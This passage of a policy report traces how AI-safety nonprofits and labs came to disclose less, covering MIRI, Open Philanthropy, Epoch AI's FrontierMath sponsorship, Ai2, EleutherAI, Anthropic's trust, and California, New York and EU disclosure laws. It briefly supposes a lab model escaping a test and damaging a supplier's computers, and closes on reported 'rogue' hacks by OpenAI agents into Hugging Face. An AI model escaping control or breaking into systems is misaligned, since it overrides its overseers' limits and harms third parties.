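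The policy doesn't seem to have hurt MIRI's funding in 2020, though Soares had expected it to make fundraising harder. By that December MIRI had received about $6.4 million for the year and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million, or 69% of the total. An organization that gets most of its money from one donor mainly has to convince that donor, who can ask questions in private. For a similar reason, the heavily indebted hospitals in Taiwan may have had less need to satisfy the public.

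MIRI remained open about its finances and strategy. In the same update, it published its budget, named its largest donors and admitted that its main project had failed. It also described some public research, such as a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, but warned that this work was not representative of its research as a whole. If growth made organizations vaguer about everything, MIRI should have become vaguer about its money and failures too. Its secrecy about research fits better with a concern that the results could be dangerous, although a default of secrecy also covers many harmless results.

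### MIRI turns to the public

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a US Senate forum. MIRI has since hired a communications team and produced a book for general readers.

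MIRI is mostly sharing a different kind of information from what it had withheld. Its communications staff said that the ideas they needed to explain were far from the research frontier. Reporters often asked them, for example, why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. An organization can answer that question while keeping all its technical results private. MIRI became much more open about its view of the risk, but that doesn't show whether it changed its mind about information hazards.

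MIRI has said fairly little about whether its earlier secrecy was a mistake. When someone asked online why it treated communication and research as separate, a staff member replied that MIRI had historically not been very good at explaining its research, partly because of deliberate secrecy and partly because communicating is hard. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), an employee offered the personal opinion that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

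MIRI's size doesn't explain its turn to the public well. MIRI was somewhat smaller when it began speaking out more, as its yearly spending had fallen from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. That alone would fit a theory that small organizations are more open, but MIRI was planning to grow again as it hired people to communicate, and it said it turned to the public because it had changed its mind about what would prevent a catastrophe.

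### Open Philanthropy's early promise

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best to donors, and later co-founded Open Philanthropy. In 2007 he wrote that large foundations that kept their data and reasoning confidential were guilty of "unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance". He thought even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside opinions.

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a branch of GiveWell that could consider any kind of giving. At its launch, GiveWell promised that interested people could read why it had made each decision and judge its thinking. The project got its new name in August 2014. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky explained that "open" meant both considering many possible causes and being transparent about its work.

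Only a few weeks later, Karnofsky (2014), in *Challenges of Transparency*, wrote that he no longer found it mysterious that foundations published so little. He described three difficulties:

- *Reputation.* Readers trusted GiveWell because its claims usually held up when they checked one. Staff therefore had to word everything carefully, and for most pages a colleague who hadn't worked on the page checked every statement.
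- *Other organizations.* Writing honestly about a grant usually means writing about the charity that received it. GiveWell let charities comment on drafts and withdraw private information, and sometimes negotiated over one page for months.
- *Unfamiliarity.* Charities are used to sending budgets and project plans. They were often surprised or alarmed to hear that a funder wanted to publish its doubts about them.

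He noted that maintaining GiveWell's reputation became harder as its audience broadened and its staff grew. This is rare direct testimony that growth makes openness harder. The difficulty increased because more people were writing under one name and more readers relied on what they wrote.

Karnofsky still thought the benefits were larger. Writing for the public forced staff to check their reasoning, and corrections from charities improved it. Readers could follow the links from any surprising claim to the evidence. He said he would seriously consider giving up the emphasis on transparency if it ever stopped doing more good than the alternatives.

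### From most grants to some

Open Philanthropy used to publish an in-depth write-up of most of its grants, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. It stopped doing this by default in September 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) said it would still explain many grants and its overall strategy, and normally list the date, amount and recipient of the others. He also said it would use the word "transparency" less, because the word suggested it would disclose nearly everything.

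He gave several reasons. Open Philanthropy had hired specialists whose judgement rested on long experience and private conversations, which they couldn't easily put on a web page. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause to fund, and they still gave only a broad outline. Publishing also became less useful as it took more work, because readers who couldn't see the full argument rarely sent useful criticism.

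Some grants had also become controversial. If Open Philanthropy described a policy campaign in detail, it could help the campaign's opponents anticipate its next steps. People might also harass the staff or misread their views. These risks to a funder's plans and reputation are quite different from the danger that MIRI worried about, because publishing the case for a grant to a lobbying group doesn't help anyone build a dangerous AI.

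The organization had also changed how it produced the write-ups. At first, one document both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public, so most of the work would have been needed even without publication. Later, grant officers wrote only the internal version, and other staff wrote the public one. This saved the officers time, but it made each public page extra work with no internal use. By 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted each page and the grant's investigator approved it. The recipient sometimes reviewed it too, and a backlog could delay publication.

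Open Philanthropy is the clearest example among the nonprofits of growth itself reducing transparency. In Greiner's model, a growing organization divides work into specialized jobs, and at Open Philanthropy this division made disclosure harder. That can happen even when leaders have nothing to hide and no rival might copy the work. But Open Philanthropy was also moving into more controversial subjects at the time, so specialization may explain only part of the change.

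### One paragraph for $14 million

Open Philanthropy's write-ups had become short by 2024. *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants* (2024) examined the largest grant in each of the funder's 30 areas on February 17, 2024. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and their write-ups averaged 2.5 paragraphs. The main text was a single paragraph for 23 of the 30. The other seven must have averaged a little over seven paragraphs, so Open Philanthropy was still explaining some grants in more depth, as Karnofsky had promised.

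The count left out headings and standard sentences, such as the one naming the grant's investigator. It also treated a bulleted list as one paragraph, which could understate the length of pages with long lists. It covers only one day and has no matching figure from before 2016, so it can't show exactly how much shorter the write-ups had become. Still, a single paragraph can't contain much of the reasoning behind a $14 million decision, and one would expect a funder to explain its largest grants most fully.

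The funder has since reduced its explanations of its grants again. From 2012 to mid-2025 it published a page for most grants with a short summary of the recipient's work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It now lists the vast majority of its grants in databases, usually within a few months of making them. It leaves a grant out in rare cases where publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective.

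This decline in openness is drift because it has lasted for a decade. It has affected disclosure of the reasons for grants much more than disclosure of the basic facts about them. Anyone can still look up which organizations received money, but it is much harder to find out why, or what doubts the funder had.

### Did Karnofsky stop needing outsiders?

In an essay a few months after the 2016 decision, Karnofsky wrote that his biggest surprise was how little he had gained from publishing. After nearly a decade of explaining his reasoning in detail, he struggled to think of cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had changed his organization's views. Most useful criticism came from a fairly small group of well-informed people who already had a relationship with the organization. Careless public statements could damage those relationships, so he thought too much openness might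 leave him with worse advice.

He also considered the less flattering possibility that he had valued public discussion when he was an outsider who wanted information, and valued it less once he could usually get that information privately. He thought this was part of the truth but that his other reasons were more important. His account suggests that growth can reduce openness even when nobody wants to hide anything. A successful funder gets invitations, expert advice and private briefings that a small one doesn't, so it has less to gain from asking the public for help.

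Readers replied that Karnofsky was counting mainly the benefits to his own organization. Strangers can learn more from a funder as it becomes more expert, even though it learns less from them. One reader said that Open Philanthropy's publications had saved months of repeated research. The objection is strong because the organization's stated mission included sharing its findings so that anyone could build on them. If it publishes only as much as helps its own decisions, it will publish too little for everyone else.

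Karnofsky listed benefits to others among his reasons for continuing to write. He remembered being frustrated that he couldn't learn how large institutions thought, and wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop if all the important conversations happened in private. Some members of the small group he relied on had probably found the organization through its public writing.

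### GiveWell kept explaining every grant

GiveWell shares Open Philanthropy's founders and early ideals, but its disclosure has remained nearly complete. GiveWell's *Our Approach to Transparency* says that it expects to publish a page for every grant it recommends, and links to its pages going back to 2014. GiveWell is also now large, having raised $415 million and directed $397 million in 2024. Growth therefore does not always lead an organization to stop explaining some of its grants.

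GiveWell and Open Philanthropy differ mainly in whom they need to convince. GiveWell asks the public to follow its recommendations, and many donors will do so only if they can check the reasoning. Open Philanthropy was set up to advise one main source of money, the foundation Good Ventures, whose founders could speak to the staff directly. Karnofsky gave this as the reason nearly complete disclosure suited GiveWell but not Open Philanthropy. This explanation also fits the finding that charities which depend more on donations tend to disclose more.

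GiveWell's choice of grants also makes openness easier, because it looks for opportunities it can justify with information anyone can see and verify. Malaria nets suit this approach because researchers have run trials and can count the nets. Open Philanthropy dropped the requirement so that it could consider riskier ideas, such as early work on AI safety, where much of the case depended on private expert judgement. GiveWell's requirement leads it to pass over some opportunities that might be excellent but are hard to defend in public.

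The two organizations are useful to compare because they began with the same leaders and the same belief in transparency. But they came to differ in both audience and subject, and either difference could explain the gap. A funder of controversial work that depended on small public donations, or a malaria charity with a single billionaire donor, would help separate the two explanations.

### Epoch AI and the secret sponsor

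Epoch AI disclosed too little in 2024 because of an agreement with OpenAI. That November, it announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The problems were supposed to be a fair test because AI companies couldn't have trained their models on them. Early versions of Epoch's paper didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

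When OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, it reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. The previous best result was 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch AI published a fuller explanation, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing for independent tests.

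Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relayed a claim that the more than 60 contributors had not known of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement.

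This mattered partly because some contributors might have refused to help a company improve its models. Also, a company that can see a test's questions and answers can use them to decide which version of a model works best, even if it never trains directly on them. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the problems for training. Outsiders couldn't check this, and such an agreement wouldn't clearly cover using the problems to compare versions.

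Epoch's explanations of the 50 reserved problems caused more confusion. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complained that one Epoch official had implied the set already existed, while another said Epoch was still working on it. Then Epoch revealed that OpenAI would own these problems too and would see the questions. Nothing suggests that the officials meant to mislead anyone, but explaining a private contract piece by piece predictably leads to conflicting statements.

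Tamay Besiroglu, who helped lead Epoch AI, said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the deal, and should have made transparency towards them a condition of it. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about sponsorship and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements to the public.

### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI has put much of this into practice. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems, which it corrected or removed in June 2026, an embarrassing admission for an organization whose business is accurate measurement. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* disclosed the payment and said that Epoch had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish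 the results however the model performed.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with the amount. It also names companies that Epoch has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch commits there to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. The page gives no amounts for the company work and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that Epoch has done three projects with OpenAI but can't tell how much it depends on the company's money.

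Epoch became more open about its backers while it grew. Coefficient Giving's listed grants to it total about $13 million up to March 2025 and about $35 million since then, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Growth may still have contributed to the original problem. Epoch said a benchmark of this quality needed substantial resources, and it approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. An organization that takes on larger projects may have to accept a partner's conditions to afford them. The danger explanation doesn't fit because a sponsor's name is not hazardous.

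Selznick's idea that organizations hide their terms with powerful backers fits better. But the contract explains only part of what Epoch withheld, because Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was involved. It seems to have failed to do so through carelessness, or perhaps reluctance to raise an awkward subject.

### Few cases, and unusually well documented ones

MIRI and Open Philanthropy both became more secretive about something for years. Epoch's silence about its sponsor lasted only a few months, so it doesn't count as drift. These cases show several ways a nonprofit can come to disclose less even if it doesn't sell a model, but not how often this happens. Even if all three had drifted and been picked at random, the share of safety nonprofits that drifted could easily be well below 100%. If it were only 37%, all three nonprofits in a random sample would have drifted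 about one time in twenty.

The documented cases probably overrepresent organizations that care about openness and are willing to defend their reasons for publishing less. MIRI and Open Philanthropy are well known partly because their leaders wrote thousands of words explaining why they would publish less. Epoch published an explanation after critics noticed the missing information. A nonprofit that quietly removed its board minutes or stopped posting research updates would leave much less evidence and might never appear in a report like this one.

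The organizations also share a funder, whose attitude to disclosure could influence all of them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied most of MIRI's money in 2020, has been Epoch's largest listed donor, and also supports GiveWell. Archived websites from many more nonprofits would be better evidence, because researchers could check whether nonprofits usually stop publishing some information after they hire more staff, take on a dominant donor or sign a contract with a lab.

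## Organizations that have stayed open

GiveWell has stayed open as it grew, and so have three other organizations that share nearly everything they make. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, releases language models together with their training data and code. EleutherAI began as a group of online volunteers trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers have maintained since 1993.

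### The Allen Institute for AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014 and funded it until he died, and his estate then continued the funding. By March 2026 it had roughly 200 staff, according to GeekWire. Ai2's own managers decide what to release.

Since early 2024, Ai2 has published the weights, data and code for its OLMo language models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a model acquired an ability, or to restart training partway through with different data. OLMo's disclosure scores rose after the first version and then stayed level.

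Ai2 was still working openly in late 2026. On November 30 it released Olmicro, a set of five small models, with checkpoints, code and training logs, and promised three more releases that week. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published the next day, offers a research agent with its technical report, code and data. The only hint that Ai2 may be becoming less open is that in October it described AstaBrief, a report-writing model, as "open-weights", a narrower term than the "fully open" it uses for other models.

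A bigger threat is that Ai2 will stop making large language models at all. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with money for specific proposals, and that it would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. A fund spokesperson replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

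Several of the people who built the models have also left. Ali Farhadi, the chief executive, stepped down in March 2026 and joined Microsoft with a co-leader of OLMo and two other senior colleagues. Nathan Lambert, who led OLMo's post-training (the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason), left in June. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he had never managed to start another big post-training project after OLMo 3.

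If Ai2 ran out of money or staff for open models, the public would lose the information even though Ai2 hadn't become secretive. A score based on Ai2's latest release would stay high until the releases stopped.

### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server that anyone could join. They had little money, so they trained their models on computers lent by Google and later by the cloud company CoreWeave. In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit with about twenty regular researchers and donations from AI companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. The researchers running each project mostly decide what to release, and they hold much of their discussion on the public server.

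EleutherAI's best-known releases are the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text for training models, and Pythia, a family of models published in 2023 with 154 checkpoints each. Ai2 presented Olmicro as a successor to Pythia, saying Pythia had been very useful to researchers but had become dated.

Openness has caused EleutherAI legal trouble. It had listed everything in the Pile, including Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In August 2023 the website hosting Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Meta had also named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model, and authors who sued Meta cited that paper.

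Meta stopped naming its data sources after that first paper. EleutherAI instead switched to public-domain and openly licensed text. In June 2025, it and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, and trained two models on it. A company competing commercially would find this harder because it would have to give up good data that its rivals kept using.

Two of EleutherAI's founders, Leahy and Black, helped found Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company, in 2022. Within months, Conjecture published a policy for keeping hazardous research internal. EleutherAI kept releasing models without Leahy and Black, so the founders' own commitment to openness can't be what kept it open, though Conjecture differed from EleutherAI in several ways, including having investors.

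### Debian

Debian began with a few dozen volunteers and has had around 1,000 voting members for about two decades. Its work has grown much more than its membership, from 474 software packages in the 1996 release to nearly 70,000 in the August 2025 release. Debian is therefore better evidence about whether openness survives a growing workload than about whether it survives a growing staff.

Debian gets most of its funding from donations, which outside charities hold for it. An elected leader appoints the people who manage releases, and the developers can overrule the leader or the release managers by vote. Anyone can read the source code, the bug reports and most of the mailing lists.

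In 1997 the developers put part of this in writing in Debian's Social Contract, promising not to hide problems and to keep the whole bug report database public at all times. Changing the contract takes a three-to-one majority. Unlike OpenAI's launch announcement, this promise specifies what information will be shared and with whom, so anyone can tell when Debian has broken it.

Debian is less open about its internal affairs. Developers have a private mailing list, and in 2005 they voted to publish its messages after three years. Nobody did the work, and developers repealed the decision in 2016. In 2022 they voted to stop publishing how each developer had voted on general resolutions, though voters can still check the count. A bitter vote the year before, about the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, had made some of them afraid of harassment.

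### What kept them open

Openness is what Ai2 and EleutherAI have to offer. Lambert described Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, and he had met many graduate students who were building on OLMo. People who only wanted a capable chatbot could get better models elsewhere, so Ai2 would lose its main advantage if it withheld its data and checkpoints. But this incentive protects Ai2's openness only as long as someone will pay for work that it gives away.

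Funders can insist on openness. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million programme at Ai2 to build open models for science. Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said in an interview published by Ai2 (2026) that the two funders had invested in systems that would be "fully open and transparent". That describes the purpose of the money, but a written condition would bind Ai2 more strongly, since the funders could stop paying if Ai2 broke it.

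Google is also giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of its weather models into an open-source climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 plans to release the tool's training code. These backers lose little by supporting openness, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people train models and Google doesn't depend on selling climate projections. A funder's priorities can also change, as may be happening with Ai2 and the Fund for Science and Technology.

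Another way to protect openness is to work in public from the start, so that work is public unless someone acts to make it private. Bug reports to Debian are public unless somebody intervenes, whereas a paper at a company that reviews each one before publication stays private until a reviewer gets to it. Many geneticists who refused to share material said it took too much effort, and working in public removes most of that effort. It also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when an organization becomes more secretive. If EleutherAI moved its discussions to a private server, their readers would notice within days, but outsiders can't tell how many papers a company has decided not to publish.

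Members who can vote or leave provide another check, as they did in the printers' union, but they may vote for less transparency when they are the ones exposed, as Debian's members did in 2022. The threat to leave is weaker in AI than in ordinary software. When Debian adopted a controversial piece of system software in 2014, opponents copied the whole system and started a rival called Devuan, using volunteers' time and ordinary computers. Someone who wanted to continue OLMo would have the data and code but would still need a great deal of computing power.

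Working in public from the start looks like the most durable of these mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on a generous funder or on managers deciding correctly each time. However, these examples include only organizations that stayed open. A fairer test would include projects that began in public and later closed, but nobody has counted them.

### Structures that protect a mission

Some AI companies have legal structures meant to stop investors from overriding their mission. People often expect these structures to keep a company open too, so it helps to check what each one requires the company to disclose, and to whom.

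A nonprofit that controls a company has to let the public see its own tax return, and state attorneys general can demand its records. The return doesn't have to cover the company's accounts, and OpenAI's didn't. Controlling a company also doesn't guarantee that the nonprofit's board will be well informed. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that most of the directors who had removed him left when he returned.

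Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh the company's stated purpose against the price of a takeover bid. Directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high bid even if they think the buyer would harm the public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes a law professor who thinks Twitter's directors were in this position when Elon Musk offered to buy the company.

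Being a public benefit corporation adds only a small duty to disclose. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where such a company must send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years on its progress toward its public benefit. The company sets its own standards for measuring that progress, and the law doesn't require it to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Many other states require similar companies to publish a report every year. When the law professor J. Haskell Murray checked some early ones in 2015, fewer than one in ten had complied.

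Anthropic does more public reporting than Delaware law requires. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) promised to publish a new edition every year and included closing comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The company assesses itself under five headings: solving the technical problems of safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. Transparency isn't one of the five, so Anthropic could become more secretive and still report good progress on all of them.

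### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is a small group of people from outside Anthropic who choose most of the company's board. Anthropic (2026) calls it an independent body designed to help the company achieve its public benefit mission. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees choose their own successors.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes how power would be divided once Anthropic went public. The Trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold special shares that give them 50.1% of shareholders' votes if most of the founders agree, which lets them elect the other three. A board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and let Anthropic's employees decide.

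*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the company's charter requires it to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the action. But the company owes this notice only to the trustees, who have no evident duty to pass it on.

When loops was writing, on October 7, 2026, the public also couldn't read the agreement that governs the Trust or a voting agreement that might limit which directors it can appoint. The Trust didn't have to file anything publicly. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz, called the Trust opaque. loops thought Anthropic might publish the agreements when it listed. In late October the company filed a prospectus with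 33 exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). It had to file one to sell shares to the public, and would have had to even without the Trust.

The trustees could still make Anthropic more open indirectly, by appointing directors who favour disclosure. But appointing outsiders may not help, since the Taiwanese hospitals with more outsiders on their boards disclosed less.

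### A mission can require secrecy

These structures protect an organization's purpose, but a purpose such as making AI safe may be a reason to publish less. MIRI did not depend on customers and took its mission very seriously, and it made nearly all its research private. Anthropic withheld its capabilities research in its early years for a similar reason.

Suppose Heron, the imaginary lab, has trustees who sincerely want AI development to go slowly and safely. Heron's researchers find a much cheaper way to train models, and the trustees agree to keep it secret because it would speed up everyone else. A few months later, one of Heron's models escapes from a test and damages a supplier's computers. The trustees agree to keep that secret too, because the news might drive customers to a less careful lab. Both decisions could be honest attempts to serve the mission. But outsiders have a strong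 interest in knowing about the escape, and they can't judge whether the trustees were right to conceal it if they don't know it happened.

A good safeguard for a lab's mission may make the lab more likely to keep secrets for the right reasons, but it doesn't let outsiders check those reasons. A rule that protects transparency has to specify what information must be shared and with whom, and someone has to be able to complain when it isn't shared.

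| Rule or structure | What the organization must disclose | To whom | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's Social Contract | All bug reports | The public | Anyone; developers can force a vote |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's tax return; other records on demand | The public; state attorneys general | Tax authorities; attorneys general |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | A statement on its public benefit every two years | Shareholders | Shareholders |
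| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of certain actions | The trustees | The trustees |

Only the first two rows give the public a right to any information, and a tax return contains nothing about a model's risks. A company could combine the approaches by committing in its charter to publicly disclose every serious incident within, say, 30 days, and making its trustees responsible for enforcing this.

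### Are they open only because they are behind?

Ai2 and EleutherAI may have stayed open because neither has a model that rivals would pay much to copy. Lambert wrote that OLMo was obviously far from the frontier in performance, even compared with models of similar size, and that fully open methods for post-training were falling further behind. Clark said Ai2's projects prove that "you can be open and still operate at the frontier", but Lambert is more believable on this because he was admitting a weakness in his own work. IBM, which scored highest on the Transparency Index, also had a fairly cheap model to protect.

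The $152 million programme comes to about $30 million a year, while leading companies spend billions. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier. If people with that ambition keep leaving for companies that keep their methods secret, Ai2 will stay open partly because those who might have wanted to compete have left.

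Being behind isn't enough to make an organization open, though. Islam and Zaman scored 27 entries whose developers released the weights but little else. These averaged about 5 out of 24 and none scored above 10, even though many of the models were well behind the best of their time. The 14 open-source entries, including OLMo, scored between 14 and 18. Part of that gap arises because releasing data and code put a model in the open-source group and also earned it points. Still, many developers with no lead to protect don't disclose their training data, so Ai2's purpose and funding must partly explain why it does.

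Nobody yet knows whether that purpose would last after success. Debian is some evidence that it could, since many companies run their servers on it and its code has remained public. But Debian has no investors, and its developers don't need billions of dollars of equipment to make the next version.

No frontier lab has accepted a binding duty to publish, so the best test of whether such a duty keeps labs open isn't possible yet. That test would compare labs with equally capable models and similar budgets, some of which had accepted the duty before they reached the frontier. If those labs kept publishing their data and methods while the others stopped, the duty would explain the difference.

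A smaller version of the test is possible at Ai2, which may be ahead in some fields even though it is behind in language models. It describes its latest OlmoEarth model for analysing satellite images as state of the art. Researchers could check whether Ai2 publishes less in the fields where it leads, especially those where companies would pay for an advantage. They could also watch the models that come out of the National Science Foundation and Nvidia programme. If one of them is good enough to sell and Ai2 still releases its data, code and checkpoints on the usual schedule, the objection will look much weaker.

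## Disclosure required by law and outside review

No frontier lab has bound itself to publish, but governments have begun to require some disclosure. California and the European Union have laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Outside evaluators have negotiated access to information that none of these laws would have given them.

### California's safety reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer of a model this large therefore has to disclose more once its annual revenue grows past $500 million.

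A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and handles catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. It must follow the framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. With each new model, it must also publish a report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

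Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but starting in 2027 the office will give lawmakers a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out names.

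This partly fills the gap in disclosure about models that labs don't release. If Heron, the imaginary lab, used a powerful model for research without releasing it, the state would get a summary of the risks, but the public would get only the general framework.

Developers can redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should therefore know that something is missing, but nobody outside the company has to check whether a redaction was necessary.

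The law also requires little detail. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. A lab could comply with either 200 pages of test results or a few paragraphs concluding that the risk is low. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't forbid vague ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

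### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

AB 2013, a California law that took effect on the same day, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of the data sets, whether the data sets contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. The law has no revenue threshold and covers systems released since 2022. It has no general exception for trade secrets, but it requires only a "high-level summary".

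xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It argued that its choice of data sets was a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the details would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was too vague and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it would have to reveal any particular trade secret. That decision left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

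The judge's reasoning also suggests that the law has revealed so little because a company can provide a high-level summary without disclosing much that a rival or a plaintiff would want. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short documents that describe their data in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed material. An author can learn from them that a company may have trained on copyrighted work, but not whether it used a particular book.

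### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. The two laws cover the same models and allow redactions for the same reasons. Because their requirements are similar, labs' documents should become more alike, which would be an example of coercive isomorphism.

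New York allows less time for reporting incidents. Developers must report to a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section on rulemaking, so the state may be able to add detail without passing another law. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

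The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template is more specific than California's law and calls for large developers to list the internet domains they took the most content from, up to the top 10%, though they can describe privately licensed data in general terms. Developers must give regulators more detailed technical documentation on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to regulators.

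A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is a poor guide to how open a company is, since signatories' scores on the 2025 Transparency Index ranged from 18 for Mistral to 95 for IBM.

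The EU can impose much larger fines than California, up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

| Law | Public gets | Only regulators get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
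| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing further | In force since January 2026; xAI failed to have it suspended |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data; some safety summaries under the code | Technical documentation; incident reports; full safety reports under the code | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

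The state laws may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The hacks that SB 53 didn't cover

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of its categories of reportable incident require harm on that scale, or at least a death or injury.

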